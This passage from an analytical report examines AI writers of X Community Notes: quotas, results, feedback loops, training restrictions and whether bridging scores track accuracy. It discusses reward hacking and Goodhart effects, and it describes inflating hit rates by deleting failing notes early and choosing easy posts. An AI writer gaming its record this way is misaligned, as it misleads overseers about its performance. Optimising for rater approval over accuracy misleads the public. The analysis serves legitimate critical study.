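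Early deletion also makes the system's record look better, because a note that the system deletes early does not receive a not-helpful verdict. The share of not-helpful notes therefore understates how often raters disliked the system's work. Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes in their own comparisons, but a success rate calculated only from notes with a verdict leaves them out. If early deletion was already in use between September 2025 and March 2026, it may explain part of the 88.8% success rate that the R Street Institute found for AI notes with a verdict.

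### Quotas as selection among writers

X also uses ratings to decide how many notes each AI writer may submit. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of not-helpful notes, divided by the number of counted notes. X calculates this rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have neither a verdict nor ten ratings, so writers can answer posts that few people see without lowering it.

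| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Net helpful notes per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

The last column is the product of the first two. A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes and would produce about twenty times as many net helpful ones. The average human writer would be allowed only five notes a day under this rule. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are helpful and 9.0% are not helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%.

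Over time, the quota gives writers that raters approve of a growing share of the notes, though it does not train any model. It also gives developers a strong reason to raise their hit rate, whether through better research, safer wording or easier posts. Deleting notes before they are judged not helpful also raises the hit rate. A writer with 100 counted notes, of which 18 become helpful and 10 become not helpful, has a hit rate of 8%, which allows 36 notes a day. If it deletes those ten before they get their verdict, they stay in the total but no longer cancel out helpful notes, so the hit rate rises to 18%, which allows 380 a day.

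X also limits how many notes a writer can submit each day. It cuts a writer to two notes a day if eight of the last ten verdicts on its notes were "not helpful". No writer may submit more than five times its recent daily average, though this limit never falls below five notes. A new writer must first submit 50 test notes with working links and acceptable scores from ClaimOpinion and an abuse classifier. Of the 65 accounts that began this test, 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and 19 of those were still active.

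A large writer can also spread its work over several accounts. The Community Writer runs more than one account and, by the paper's counts, submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day. X's API documentation gives a limit of 250 submission requests a day, so it is unclear whether a single account can reach 500.

### The results for June 2026

Miller and colleagues stopped changing the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it. In those four weeks, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those that reached helpful status. Its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings and 55% of the views of helpful notes. Per rating received, it produced nearly four times as many helpful notes as all other writers combined.

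Factors other than better writing also contributed to these results. Choosing which posts to write about raises the success rate, and deleting notes once they start to do badly stops them from using up more ratings. Speed also helps explain the large share of views. The Community Writer had the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed notes. Among notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison, it had the highest rate of helpful status, but its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for differences in cost or in the feeds that writers used.

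All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so these figures come from the system's own developer. However, X publishes the underlying notes and ratings, and the code release lists the Community Writer's accounts, so others can check the main counts. Indicator, a news site, analysed the public data and found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, which also suggests that AI writers had become this important.

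The outcomes in the paper are statuses, ratings and views. They show that contributors often accept the Community Writer's notes, and with relatively little effort, but they don't show whether the training made the notes more accurate.

If the Community Writer produces more than half of the notes rated helpful, a future version trained on recent helpful notes would learn largely from its predecessor's notes. Miller and colleagues do not say whether they exclude the system's own notes from CN Grok's training data. If they don't, a note that raters marked helpful because its error was persuasive could become a training example of a good note.

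### Notes that change in response to suggestions

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI model drafts a note and contributors ask for changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* identifies the model as Grok. The contributors' feedback changes the text of that note, but the published description does not mention any training on the feedback.

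When a contributor with a strong writing record flags a post, Grok researches it and drafts a note. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on a language model's estimate of accuracy. Contributors then rate the draft and can write suggestions. X calculates a score once there are at least five ratings, and the system decides whether a new version would be an improvement. It replaces a rejected note fairly readily but rarely changes a helpful one, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. The status becomes final after two weeks without changes.

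*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, by researchers at the University of Washington, studies every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. It covers 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Most of the feedback was ratings without written suggestions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify about 10,500 written suggestions, after checking its labels against their own on a sample.

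About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note under the programme's rules, 16% asked for more context, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Almost half of the suggestions had no link or anything else that a reader could check independently.

The researchers then used Grok 4.20 to judge which suggestions had made it into the next version. The system took up 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of editing suggestions, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgements. In their abstract, the researchers instead name factual corrections and added context as the suggestions most likely to be taken up. The system seems more likely to take up suggestions that are specific and easy to check. Because Grok chooses which ones to use, a suggestion that raters across the spectrum would support can still fail to change the note.

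Both the last version of a note and its best version had higher bridging scores on average than the first, and notes with more versions gained more. The researchers conclude that human feedback improves the notes. This is plausible, but part of the rise could come from chance. The system is more likely to replace drafts with low scores, and some of those drafts will have scored low partly because of which raters they happened to get. Their replacements would tend to score higher even with the same text. In the researchers' model, a version that started 0.1 lower gained about 0.067 more at the next revision. We would expect this either from chance or from weak notes having more room to improve. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the two versions had largely different raters. To separate these explanations, X could show some drafts to new raters without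 changing them.

The researchers also looked at 285 revisions that had taken up at least one suggestion. Revisions that responded to a challenge to a claim gained about 0.085 in bridging score, and responses to editing suggestions or comments on the programme's rules gained about as much. Added context and criticism of sources had no statistically clear effect. Whether a suggestion came with a link or could be checked in some other way also made no measurable difference. A sample this small could miss moderate effects. But if the pattern held in more data, a reward based on these gains would teach a model to follow challenges whether or not they came with evidence.

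The contributors who rate these notes are also more experienced and more polarised than other raters, and 83% have earned the right to write notes themselves. Revisions that included a suggestion from someone far from the centre tended to gain less. A developer who used the suggestions as training data would therefore have to consider who made each suggestion as well as its content.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes achieved the helpful status that makes a note public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, half the number a note usually needs, while other AI notes had 12 and human notes had 23. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the text.

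### Lessons kept outside the model

A system can also learn from experience without changing the model's weights. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, which writes notes on health claims and stores lessons from each case. After EvoNote researches a post and writes a note, a second model assesses the whole process. It checks whether the note is understandable, helps people interpret the health risk and act safely, and uses evidence with appropriate caution. Another component turns the assessment into short instructions for later cases.

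Each instruction has three parts: the situation where it applies, the recommended action, and the stage of work it belongs to. For example, if EvoNote mishandles a statistic, it can store an instruction to check the original source, the denominator and the context whenever a similar numerical claim appears. For a new post, it retrieves the instructions whose situation descriptions share the most words with the current case. EvoNote collected 4,277 instructions over 1,200 posts.

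These lessons come from a model's assessments, so EvoNote doesn't really learn from the community. Ratings mainly helped choose the test cases. Half of the 1,200 posts had a human note that raters found helpful, and the other half had one they found not helpful. The Community Writer's filter for recent patterns is a simpler memory, but it uses actual raters' verdicts.

A judge based on GPT-4.1 preferred EvoNote's notes to the human ones in 89.6% of cases, counting ties as half. Raters had already rejected half of those human notes, which makes the result less impressive. Removing EvoNote's memory lowered its win rate to 84.3%. The memory made no difference in the 38 cases with no similar earlier post, which is some evidence that the gain came from the stored lessons themselves.

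The same kind of judge accepted only 38.3% of the human notes as helpful, although raters had approved 50% of them. Fu and colleagues think raters can overlook irrelevant or misrepresented evidence. The judge may also make mistakes. Nobody has tested EvoNote's notes with real raters on X.

Developers can read a memory of this type and delete any bad instructions they find. It is harder to locate a bad tendency that a model like CN Grok has learned in training. But Fu and colleagues warn that a system that learns from its own cases can reinforce its early misconceptions. Community ratings come from outside the system, so a memory based on them would correct some of these misconceptions, but it would also introduce any errors the raters share.

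### Who may train on the ratings

Outside developers can copy most of these methods, but probably not the training of CN Grok. In its Developer Agreement, X (2025) forbids them to use its API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model", and its pay-per-use agreement has the same clause. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, dates the ban to 4 June 2025, less than four weeks before Li and colleagues posted their proposal for this kind of training.

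The agreement defines X content as posts and any other data that X provides through the API or by other authorised means. This appears to include the notes and ratings that anyone can download. Which models the ban covers is less clear, because the agreement does not define "foundation or frontier model". In its broadest sense, the term includes even the small language model behind ClaimOpinion, but X itself publishes the code for fine-tuning that model on its notes, so the clause is probably not aimed at small classifiers. Fine-tuning a general language model to write notes is much closer to what the clause describes, even if the model is small enough for a university to run.

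Outside researchers can analyse the ratings, prompt existing models, select among drafts and build memories. They can probably also train a small model to predict ratings, but they would risk breaking X's terms if they then used its predictions to train a model that writes notes. Using scores from X's note-evaluation service as the reward would fall under the ban on training with the API.

Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the public API and follows the same operating rules as every other AI writer. But developers don't have equal access to training data, since SpaceXAI can post-train its own models on Community Notes data. Some outside developers also train models for their bots. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, for example, describes a bot that checks political claims with a lightly fine-tuned open-source model. These developers need X's permission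 to train on its data, or must get data elsewhere.

The restriction matters for research on accuracy because the most direct experiment would train one model on bridging scores, leave another without that training, and have fact-checkers compare their notes. SpaceXAI can currently run that experiment with X's full record of ratings. An independent group without SpaceXAI's permission would have to recruit its own raters and would have far fewer ratings to train on.

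## Are notes that win approval across political camps accurate?

Raters can give helpful status to a false note or withhold it from an accurate one. Studies of past notes give some idea of how common each mistake was before anyone trained a model on helpfulness scores.

### False notes that gain helpful status

When Miller and colleagues describe community notes as accurate, they rely on a research letter that Allen and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. The letter covers notes X attached to posts about COVID-19 vaccines in the year from 12 December 2022. The Washington Times (2024) reported that there were 657 such notes. Allen and colleagues randomly sampled 205 of them. Their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers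 found 97.5% of the sampled notes entirely accurate (200 notes), 2% partially accurate (four) and 0.5% inaccurate (one).

Few false notes about vaccines won approval that year. Even with sampling error, the share of approved vaccine notes with any inaccuracy was probably below about 6%. But vaccines are a favourable subject for such a test, because writers could draw on a large scientific literature and reviewers could use it to settle most claims. Disputes about a politician's record or a breaking news story are harder for both. The sample also ends 21 months before X had its first AI note writer, so it doesn't show how accurate AI-written notes are.

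*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) cites earlier work that found high agreement between notes and the judgements of professional fact-checkers. How much this tells us depends on what the researchers compared. For example, the draft about murders said they fell, when police records showed a rise of 8%. A fact-checker would still agree with the draft that the original post, which claimed that murders had doubled, was misleading. A study that compares only verdicts on posts would therefore count this false note as a success.

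Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also mention that in X's pilot, people who saw a selected note were less inclined to believe the misleading post. This is evidence that notes persuade people, but it doesn't show that the notes are accurate, because a false note can persuade people too.

### Accurate notes that never appear

To find accurate notes that failed, researchers would have to check the notes that never reached helpful status, which far outnumber those that did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the problem indirectly by asking which subjects have the most notes that fail, relative to the number proposed. They ran their own copy of the core algorithm on the 1.88 million notes proposed on X up to 1 March 2025, using about 135 million ratings. Its bridging scores predicted X's decisions well, with an AUC of 0.92 for helpful status and 0.97 for not-helpful.

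To measure political position independently of the ratings, they also looked at which members of parliament an account follows. They placed accounts that follow similar politicians close together on a map and used an expert survey of political parties to interpret the map's directions. In the 13 countries with enough data to compare this map with the algorithm's results, an account's position on the country's main political divide predicted the sign of the note factor for notes on its posts, with an average AUC of 0.81. In the United States the divide is between left and right, while in Japan and Brazil it also involves attitudes to elites. The algorithm therefore seems to find the main political conflict in each country.

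Of the notes that called a post misleading, 12.0% reached helpful status, 2.8% were rated not helpful and 85.2% got neither verdict. Notes about elections did worse than the average for the same weeks in all four elections that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined.

| Election | Election notes that reached helpful status | All notes in the same period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% | 0.47 |
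| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 0.75 |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% | 0.76 |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% | 0.72 |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the consensus rule causes this gap. A note on a question that divides a country's main camps will usually fail, whether or not it is factual, because the rule requires the camps to agree. With a balanced jury, μ at 0.3 and no shrinkage, a note needs an average predicted rating of 0.70 to reach a bridging score of 0.40. If one camp rates it 0.95, the other must rate it at least 0.45. If the second camp rates a correct note 0.40, its score is 0.375, which is too low for it to be shown to the public.

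This argument is based on how the rule works. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test it by changing the rule, and did not check whether the failed notes were accurate. Elections may also attract more partisan writers, whose notes deserve to fail more often. So we can't treat the gap between 6.9% and 14.7% as the share of accurate notes that the rule suppressed.

Still, the algorithm probably suppresses some helpful notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, where the quality of each note is known, it withheld many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a real case in which dozens of notes on a false claim about a Los Angeles vote count failed to reach consensus.

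Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures on sources support the same conclusion. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited a professional fact-check reached helpful status. That is well above average, but nearly four in five did not reach it. Some of those probably had too few ratings, and citing a fact-check does not guarantee that a note is right, but it is unlikely that most of them were wrong.

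The success rate of these notes was also higher for contributors whom the algorithm places on the right (26.9%) than for those on the left (17.6%). One possible explanation is that contributors mostly challenge posts from the other side, and left-leaning contributors cite fact-checks more often. A right-leaning contributor who cites a fact-check would then often be correcting a left-leaning post with a kind of source the left already uses. If so, a reward based on bridging scores would value the same kind of evidence differently depending on whose post the note corrects.

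Differences in score between drafts for the same post affect a model's training more than low scores across a whole topic. Suppose a post claims that officials threw away ballots. One draft says that the county counted those ballots and links to its records. Another says only that counting takes several days. Both are true, but only the first contradicts the post. If one camp resents the first draft enough, the model learns to write the second. Raters do object to such omissions to some extent. In Li and Bakker's data, "missing key points" was the most common complaint about both AI and human notes.

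### How each camp rated AI notes

Li and Bakker's field test shows how raters on each side responded to AI notes. They compared the 1,614 notes their system published on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They counted raters with a factor below −0.15 as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. The table gives the average percentage of helpful ratings per note.

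| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.55 | 68.10 | 11.45 |
| Neutral | 89.58 | 76.83 | 12.75 |
| Right-leaning | 73.13 | 67.46 | 5.67 |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the gap was smallest on the right. The gap on the right nearly disappears in a statistical model that accounts for differences in rater leniency and note quality. In that model, the AI advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right. Another version of the model uses each rater's exact factor. Its coefficients imply that the advantage falls to zero at a factor of about +0.55 and that raters further to the right would favour the human notes. The AI writer's choice of sources may partly explain the smaller advantage on the right, since it cited Reuters and the BBC four to five times as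 often as human writers did, but Li and Bakker did not test this explanation.

They did not measure accuracy either. They analysed ratings, tags and the reputation of the websites that notes cited. Their closest measure was the tag for incorrect information, which raters can tick when they mark a note somewhat helpful or not helpful. On posts with both kinds of note, raters were about as likely to tick it for AI notes (24.0% of such ratings) as for human notes (22.6%), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). AI notes received fewer of these critical ratings, so complaints about errors were probably rarer overall.

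The clearer differences were in tone and sourcing. On average, 15.4% of an AI note's critics tagged it as argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for a human note. Among raters who liked a note at least somewhat, 58.2% credited AI notes with good sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes.

Outside ratings of websites by Media Bias/Fact Check support the raters' view of the sources. Sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those in human notes, although the ratings covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links. A reputable website is still weak evidence that a particular claim is true. The false draft, for example, cited a real report on murders. Accurate notes can also cite weak sources. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 7% of the notes in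 the vaccine sample cited sources of low credibility. That is about 14 of the 205 notes, and only five notes in the sample contained any inaccuracy, so at least nine accurate notes cited weak sources.

Li and Bakker's results also suggest that an audit of vaccine notes would make AI writers look better than they are overall. Raters preferred AI notes most strongly on health and medicine and on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated images and videos, the AI notes had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker point out that their system lacked tools such as reverse image search, which are often needed to detect fakes.

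### Experts and partisans on the same notes

An experiment in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between partisan approval and expert opinion. In 2023, 432 Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on 40 political posts, first alone and then in pairs. Another 805 Democrats and 805 Republicans rated the resulting 648 notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10, with about five raters from each party per note. Three experts, all doctoral students from outside the United States, also rated every note and largely agreed with one another.

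| Raters | Notes by individuals | Notes by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Democrats | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Republicans | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical average ratings, while the experts' averages were 1.4 to 1.8 points lower. Agreement between the parties therefore did not mean that experts rated the notes as highly. A constant gap would not harm training, though, because only the differences between drafts matter there. It matters more whether partisans and experts preferred the same notes. Juncosa and colleagues don't report the correlation between their ratings, but they have published the data needed to calculate it.

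They do report which changes raised a note's score when a pair revised it, and these were similar across the three groups. An extra link was associated with a gain of 1.07 points from experts, 1.20 from Democrats and 1.21 from Republicans. Ten extra words were associated with gains of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.27, respectively. Adding figures may have raised the experts' scores more than the partisans', but the evidence is weak. All three groups also saw more improvement in notes revised by pairs who did not know each other's politics.

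So partisans and experts seem to value some of the same features. But a model trained on these ratings could easily learn to add links and words without making its claims more accurate. The experts, like the partisans, rated helpfulness, and their instructions mentioned context, fairness, relevance, readability and sources. Nobody scored the notes for accuracy, so the experiment only compares partisans' approval with experts' approval.

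### What 97.5% accuracy leaves open

The accuracy of displayed notes depends on how accurate the proposed notes were and how much more often raters approved the accurate ones. The odds that a displayed note is accurate equal the odds that a proposed note is accurate, multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for accurate notes to the rate for inaccurate ones. In the vaccine sample, 97.5% of displayed notes were accurate, which is odds of 39 to 1. Several combinations of those two factors would produce the same odds.

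| Accurate share of proposed notes | Odds | How many times more often raters must approve accurate notes |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 39 to 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 39 |

If the first row were right, raters would approve false notes as often as true ones, and the accuracy of the notes the public saw would be due entirely to the writers. If the last row were right, raters would be excellent at telling true notes from false ones. We can't determine which row is closest from the vaccine study, because it looked only at notes that X had displayed.

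The difference matters for training. Suppose that 95% of proposed notes were accurate and that raters approved accurate notes about twice as often as inaccurate ones. If the same raters then judged notes from a writer who was accurate only 60% of the time, about 75% of the displayed notes would be accurate. The raters would be no worse than before, but they would have more errors to catch and would still miss many.

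The approval ratio can also change. People who are trying to be right make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table or trusting an old article. The ratio in past data reflects how well raters notice mistakes like these. Training may instead favour errors that raters seldom notice. The ratio could be much lower for those errors, and below 1 for the most persuasive ones.

Li and Bakker found that human notes with more links got higher ratings, by 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation in the number of links. Among AI notes, the number of links made practically no difference. This may be because the AI writer researched every note and always had to supply working links, so an extra link didn't distinguish a careful note from a careless one. This pattern might not hold for accuracy. But a reward model trained on human notes would probably have learned to favour links, which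 would be of little use for comparing AI drafts.

### Why falsehoods might still struggle

The R Street Institute, which supports the bridging approach, treats agreement between people with different perspectives as a signal of quality and neutrality. Raters can open a note's sources, and those whose side it criticises have a reason to do so. In the example with a threshold of 0.40, a false note against a right-wing politician would need a rating of at least 0.45 from the right even if the left rated it 0.95, so it would have to convince many of the people most eager to expose it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite research in which ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

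This argument is strong for notes on partisan disputes, where a false note is likely to meet informed opposition. It is weaker where no camp has a stake. Notes about scams do so well partly because hardly anyone defends scams. But if a note wrongly calls a small company fraudulent, perhaps only the company and its customers will care enough to check. Raters of all political views could approve the note because it sounds plausible and includes a link.

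Whether these notes are accurate also depends on who rates them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says such programmes assume that contributors are diverse, independent and judge in good faith. It warns that without free media and an uninhibited civil society, Meta's programme risks publishing misleading notes during elections. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of notes on X, found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust notes, but that the system is less rigorous than traditional fact-checking.

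A strict rule may still be right for deciding which notes to display. If X considers a false note under a post worse than a missing one, it can demand broad agreement and accept that many accurate notes will fail. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the platform controls this trade-off through its thresholds and penalties. But training on the bridging score uses the score without the threshold that makes display decisions cautious. An accurate draft that one camp dislikes then loses reward even if X would not have displayed any of the drafts.

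## Why could the score stop tracking accuracy once a model is trained on it?

A careful volunteer probably checks the facts, cites a reputable source and keeps a civil tone. These qualities tend to go together in past notes, so a high score is some evidence of accuracy. But a model in training can improve one quality without the others. If a smoother tone raises the score more easily than better fact-checking does, the model will mostly learn the tone.

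### Three sources of approval

We can split a note's appeal to raters into three parts. Let t be the accuracy that raters can detect, for instance because the link under the runway photograph leads to a newspaper from 2017. Let s be appeal that all camps share but that is unrelated to accuracy, such as polish, a calm tone, a familiar source or a bland, inoffensive style. Let p be appeal to one camp, such as a jab at a politician it dislikes.

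The bridging algorithm assigns most of p to the note factor, so a model trained on the bridging score gets a reward close to t + s. An error that no rater notices, such as the wrong year in the false draft about murder figures, does not lower t.

### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts for a post, and t and s vary independently among them, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score, t + s, has a standard deviation of √2, so the best-scoring draft is on average about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50, above the mean score. Since t and s contribute equally to the spread, on average half of this gain, 1.25, is accuracy and the other half is s.

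| Number of drafts | Gain in score | Gain in accuracy | Gain in accuracy if chosen on accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Accuracy improves in every row, but a developer who selects on the score needs about 100 drafts to get what 16 would give if selected on accuracy. (ClaimOpinion picks from up to three drafts per model, and Supernotes picks from 100, though real drafts would not follow these neat distributions.)

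If p also counted, with the same spread, the best of 16 would gain 1.02 each in accuracy, s and p. Bridging removes p, which raises the gains in both accuracy and s to 1.25. It therefore protects against partisan flattery but not against errors that all camps share or overlook.

The even split depends on t and s having the same spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this simple case: accuracy's share of the gain is its variance divided by the total variance. If a model researches well, its drafts may mostly agree on the facts and differ in wording. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for t and still 1 for s, accuracy's share falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and the best of 16 drafts gains only 0.39 in accuracy. Training may therefore improve the facts at first and then, as the drafts become equally accurate, mostly adjust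 the style.

Sixteen drafts from one model are also unlikely to be independent. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) sampled sets of four answers to everyday questions from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. The study was about values rather than facts, but the same problem could affect notes. If all 16 drafts shared three quarters of the variance in t and s, the gains would halve, to 1.25 in score and 0.62 in accuracy. Selection also can't choose a draft that states an unwelcome fact if the model never writes one.

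### When the facts are already right

There is a limit to how accurate a note can be. Once it gives the correct year for a photograph, a writer can't make the year more correct but can usually still find a slightly more agreeable way to state it.

Suppose half of the starting model's drafts contain an error that raters can detect (t = −1) and half do not (t = +1), while s varies as before. With the usual penalty for distance from the starting model, the average s at the optimum is 1/β, where a smaller β means stronger training.

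| β | Drafts without a detectable error | Average s |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 4 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 removes an error from about 15 drafts in every 100, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 removes an error from fewer than two and doubles the average s. The increase in s is harmless if s is only polish, because readers then get accurate notes that are unusually pleasant to read.

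Training on the score does harm when making a note less upsetting also makes it less accurate. Suppose a draft leaves out an awkward fact. Its score falls by 0.3 because some raters notice the gap, but rises by 0.4 because nothing in the remaining text upsets anyone. The net gain is 0.1, so training favours the omission.

If such trade-offs are common enough, accuracy can fall from the start. If s has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with t, the score has the same spread as in the first example, and the best of 16 drafts again gains 2.50. But that draft is on average 0.62 less accurate than a randomly chosen one. A developer who looked only at the score could not tell this case from the one where accuracy rose by 1.25.

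If volunteers' notes already showed a trade-off between score and accuracy, the high-scoring notes would be less accurate than the low-scoring ones, and fact-checkers could detect this by sampling both. It would be harder for them to detect a trade-off that begins only once training has produced notes unlike any that volunteers wrote.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each could affect a model that writes notes.

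The 16 drafts are an example of regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winning draft is less accurate than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. By itself, however, it only means that accuracy improves more slowly than the scores suggest.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score favors notes so unlike earlier ones that the old relationship between score and accuracy no longer holds. Suppose nearly all past notes had one to three links, and those with more links got better ratings. A reward model might extend the trend and give a high score to a note with ten links, although its training data included no ratings of such notes. Adding links may also stop improving a note, since three links can support three claims but a short note doesn't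 make enough claims to need ten.

Causal Goodhart can arise when the measure and the goal share a cause. If careful volunteers check their facts and cite well-known newspapers, notes that cite those newspapers tend to be accurate. A model that learns to cite them gets a higher score without doing any of the checking that made the volunteers' notes accurate.

The adversarial kind involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. X gives developers a similar opportunity because its quotas depend on a writer's hit rate, which developers can raise by choosing posts on which almost any competent note succeeds.

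Whether accuracy lags behind the score or falls depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the relationship between the score and the goal turns negative among the highest-scoring items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal. In its terms, Goodhart's law is strong when optimising the measure drives the goal towards its minimum.

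Some features of notes point towards the worse case. Accuracy has a ceiling, so t cannot have a thick upper tail, while s could have one if a few drafts are exceptionally persuasive. However, ratings also have a ceiling, which limits how much reward a policy can get from s. With a balanced jury, μ at 0.3 and no shrinkage, unanimous approval gives a bridging score of only 0.70. A false draft at 0.60 could still beat an accurate one at 0.50.

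### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one, whose "gold" score they treated as the truth.

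The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For selection of the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a is the initial slope and b determines how quickly the curve bends down. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the last d, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for selection from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

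"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot produce a fall. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data also helped. Penalizing the divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although the paper cautions that this may depend on the settings. If this holds for notes, the penalty in RLCF would control how far training goes without improving what the policy learns.

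Developers cannot avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements were used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length, a feature that such training often exploits, did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Correcting for one known form of s may likewise lead the policy to exploit another.

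X's huge supply of ratings would help less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true gain a given amount of data can support. They derived a limit that grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Going from 1 million to 100 million comparisons would then raise the limit by only about 15%, if K is large enough not to matter. A developer should also increase K only in line with log M, because going further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

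To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, the best gain closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but would imply that the gain rises by about 33% rather than 15%. √M fitted much worse (0.803). The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The tests covered selecting and reweighting existing answers, and the limit has not yet been tested with human preferences or in an actual training run.

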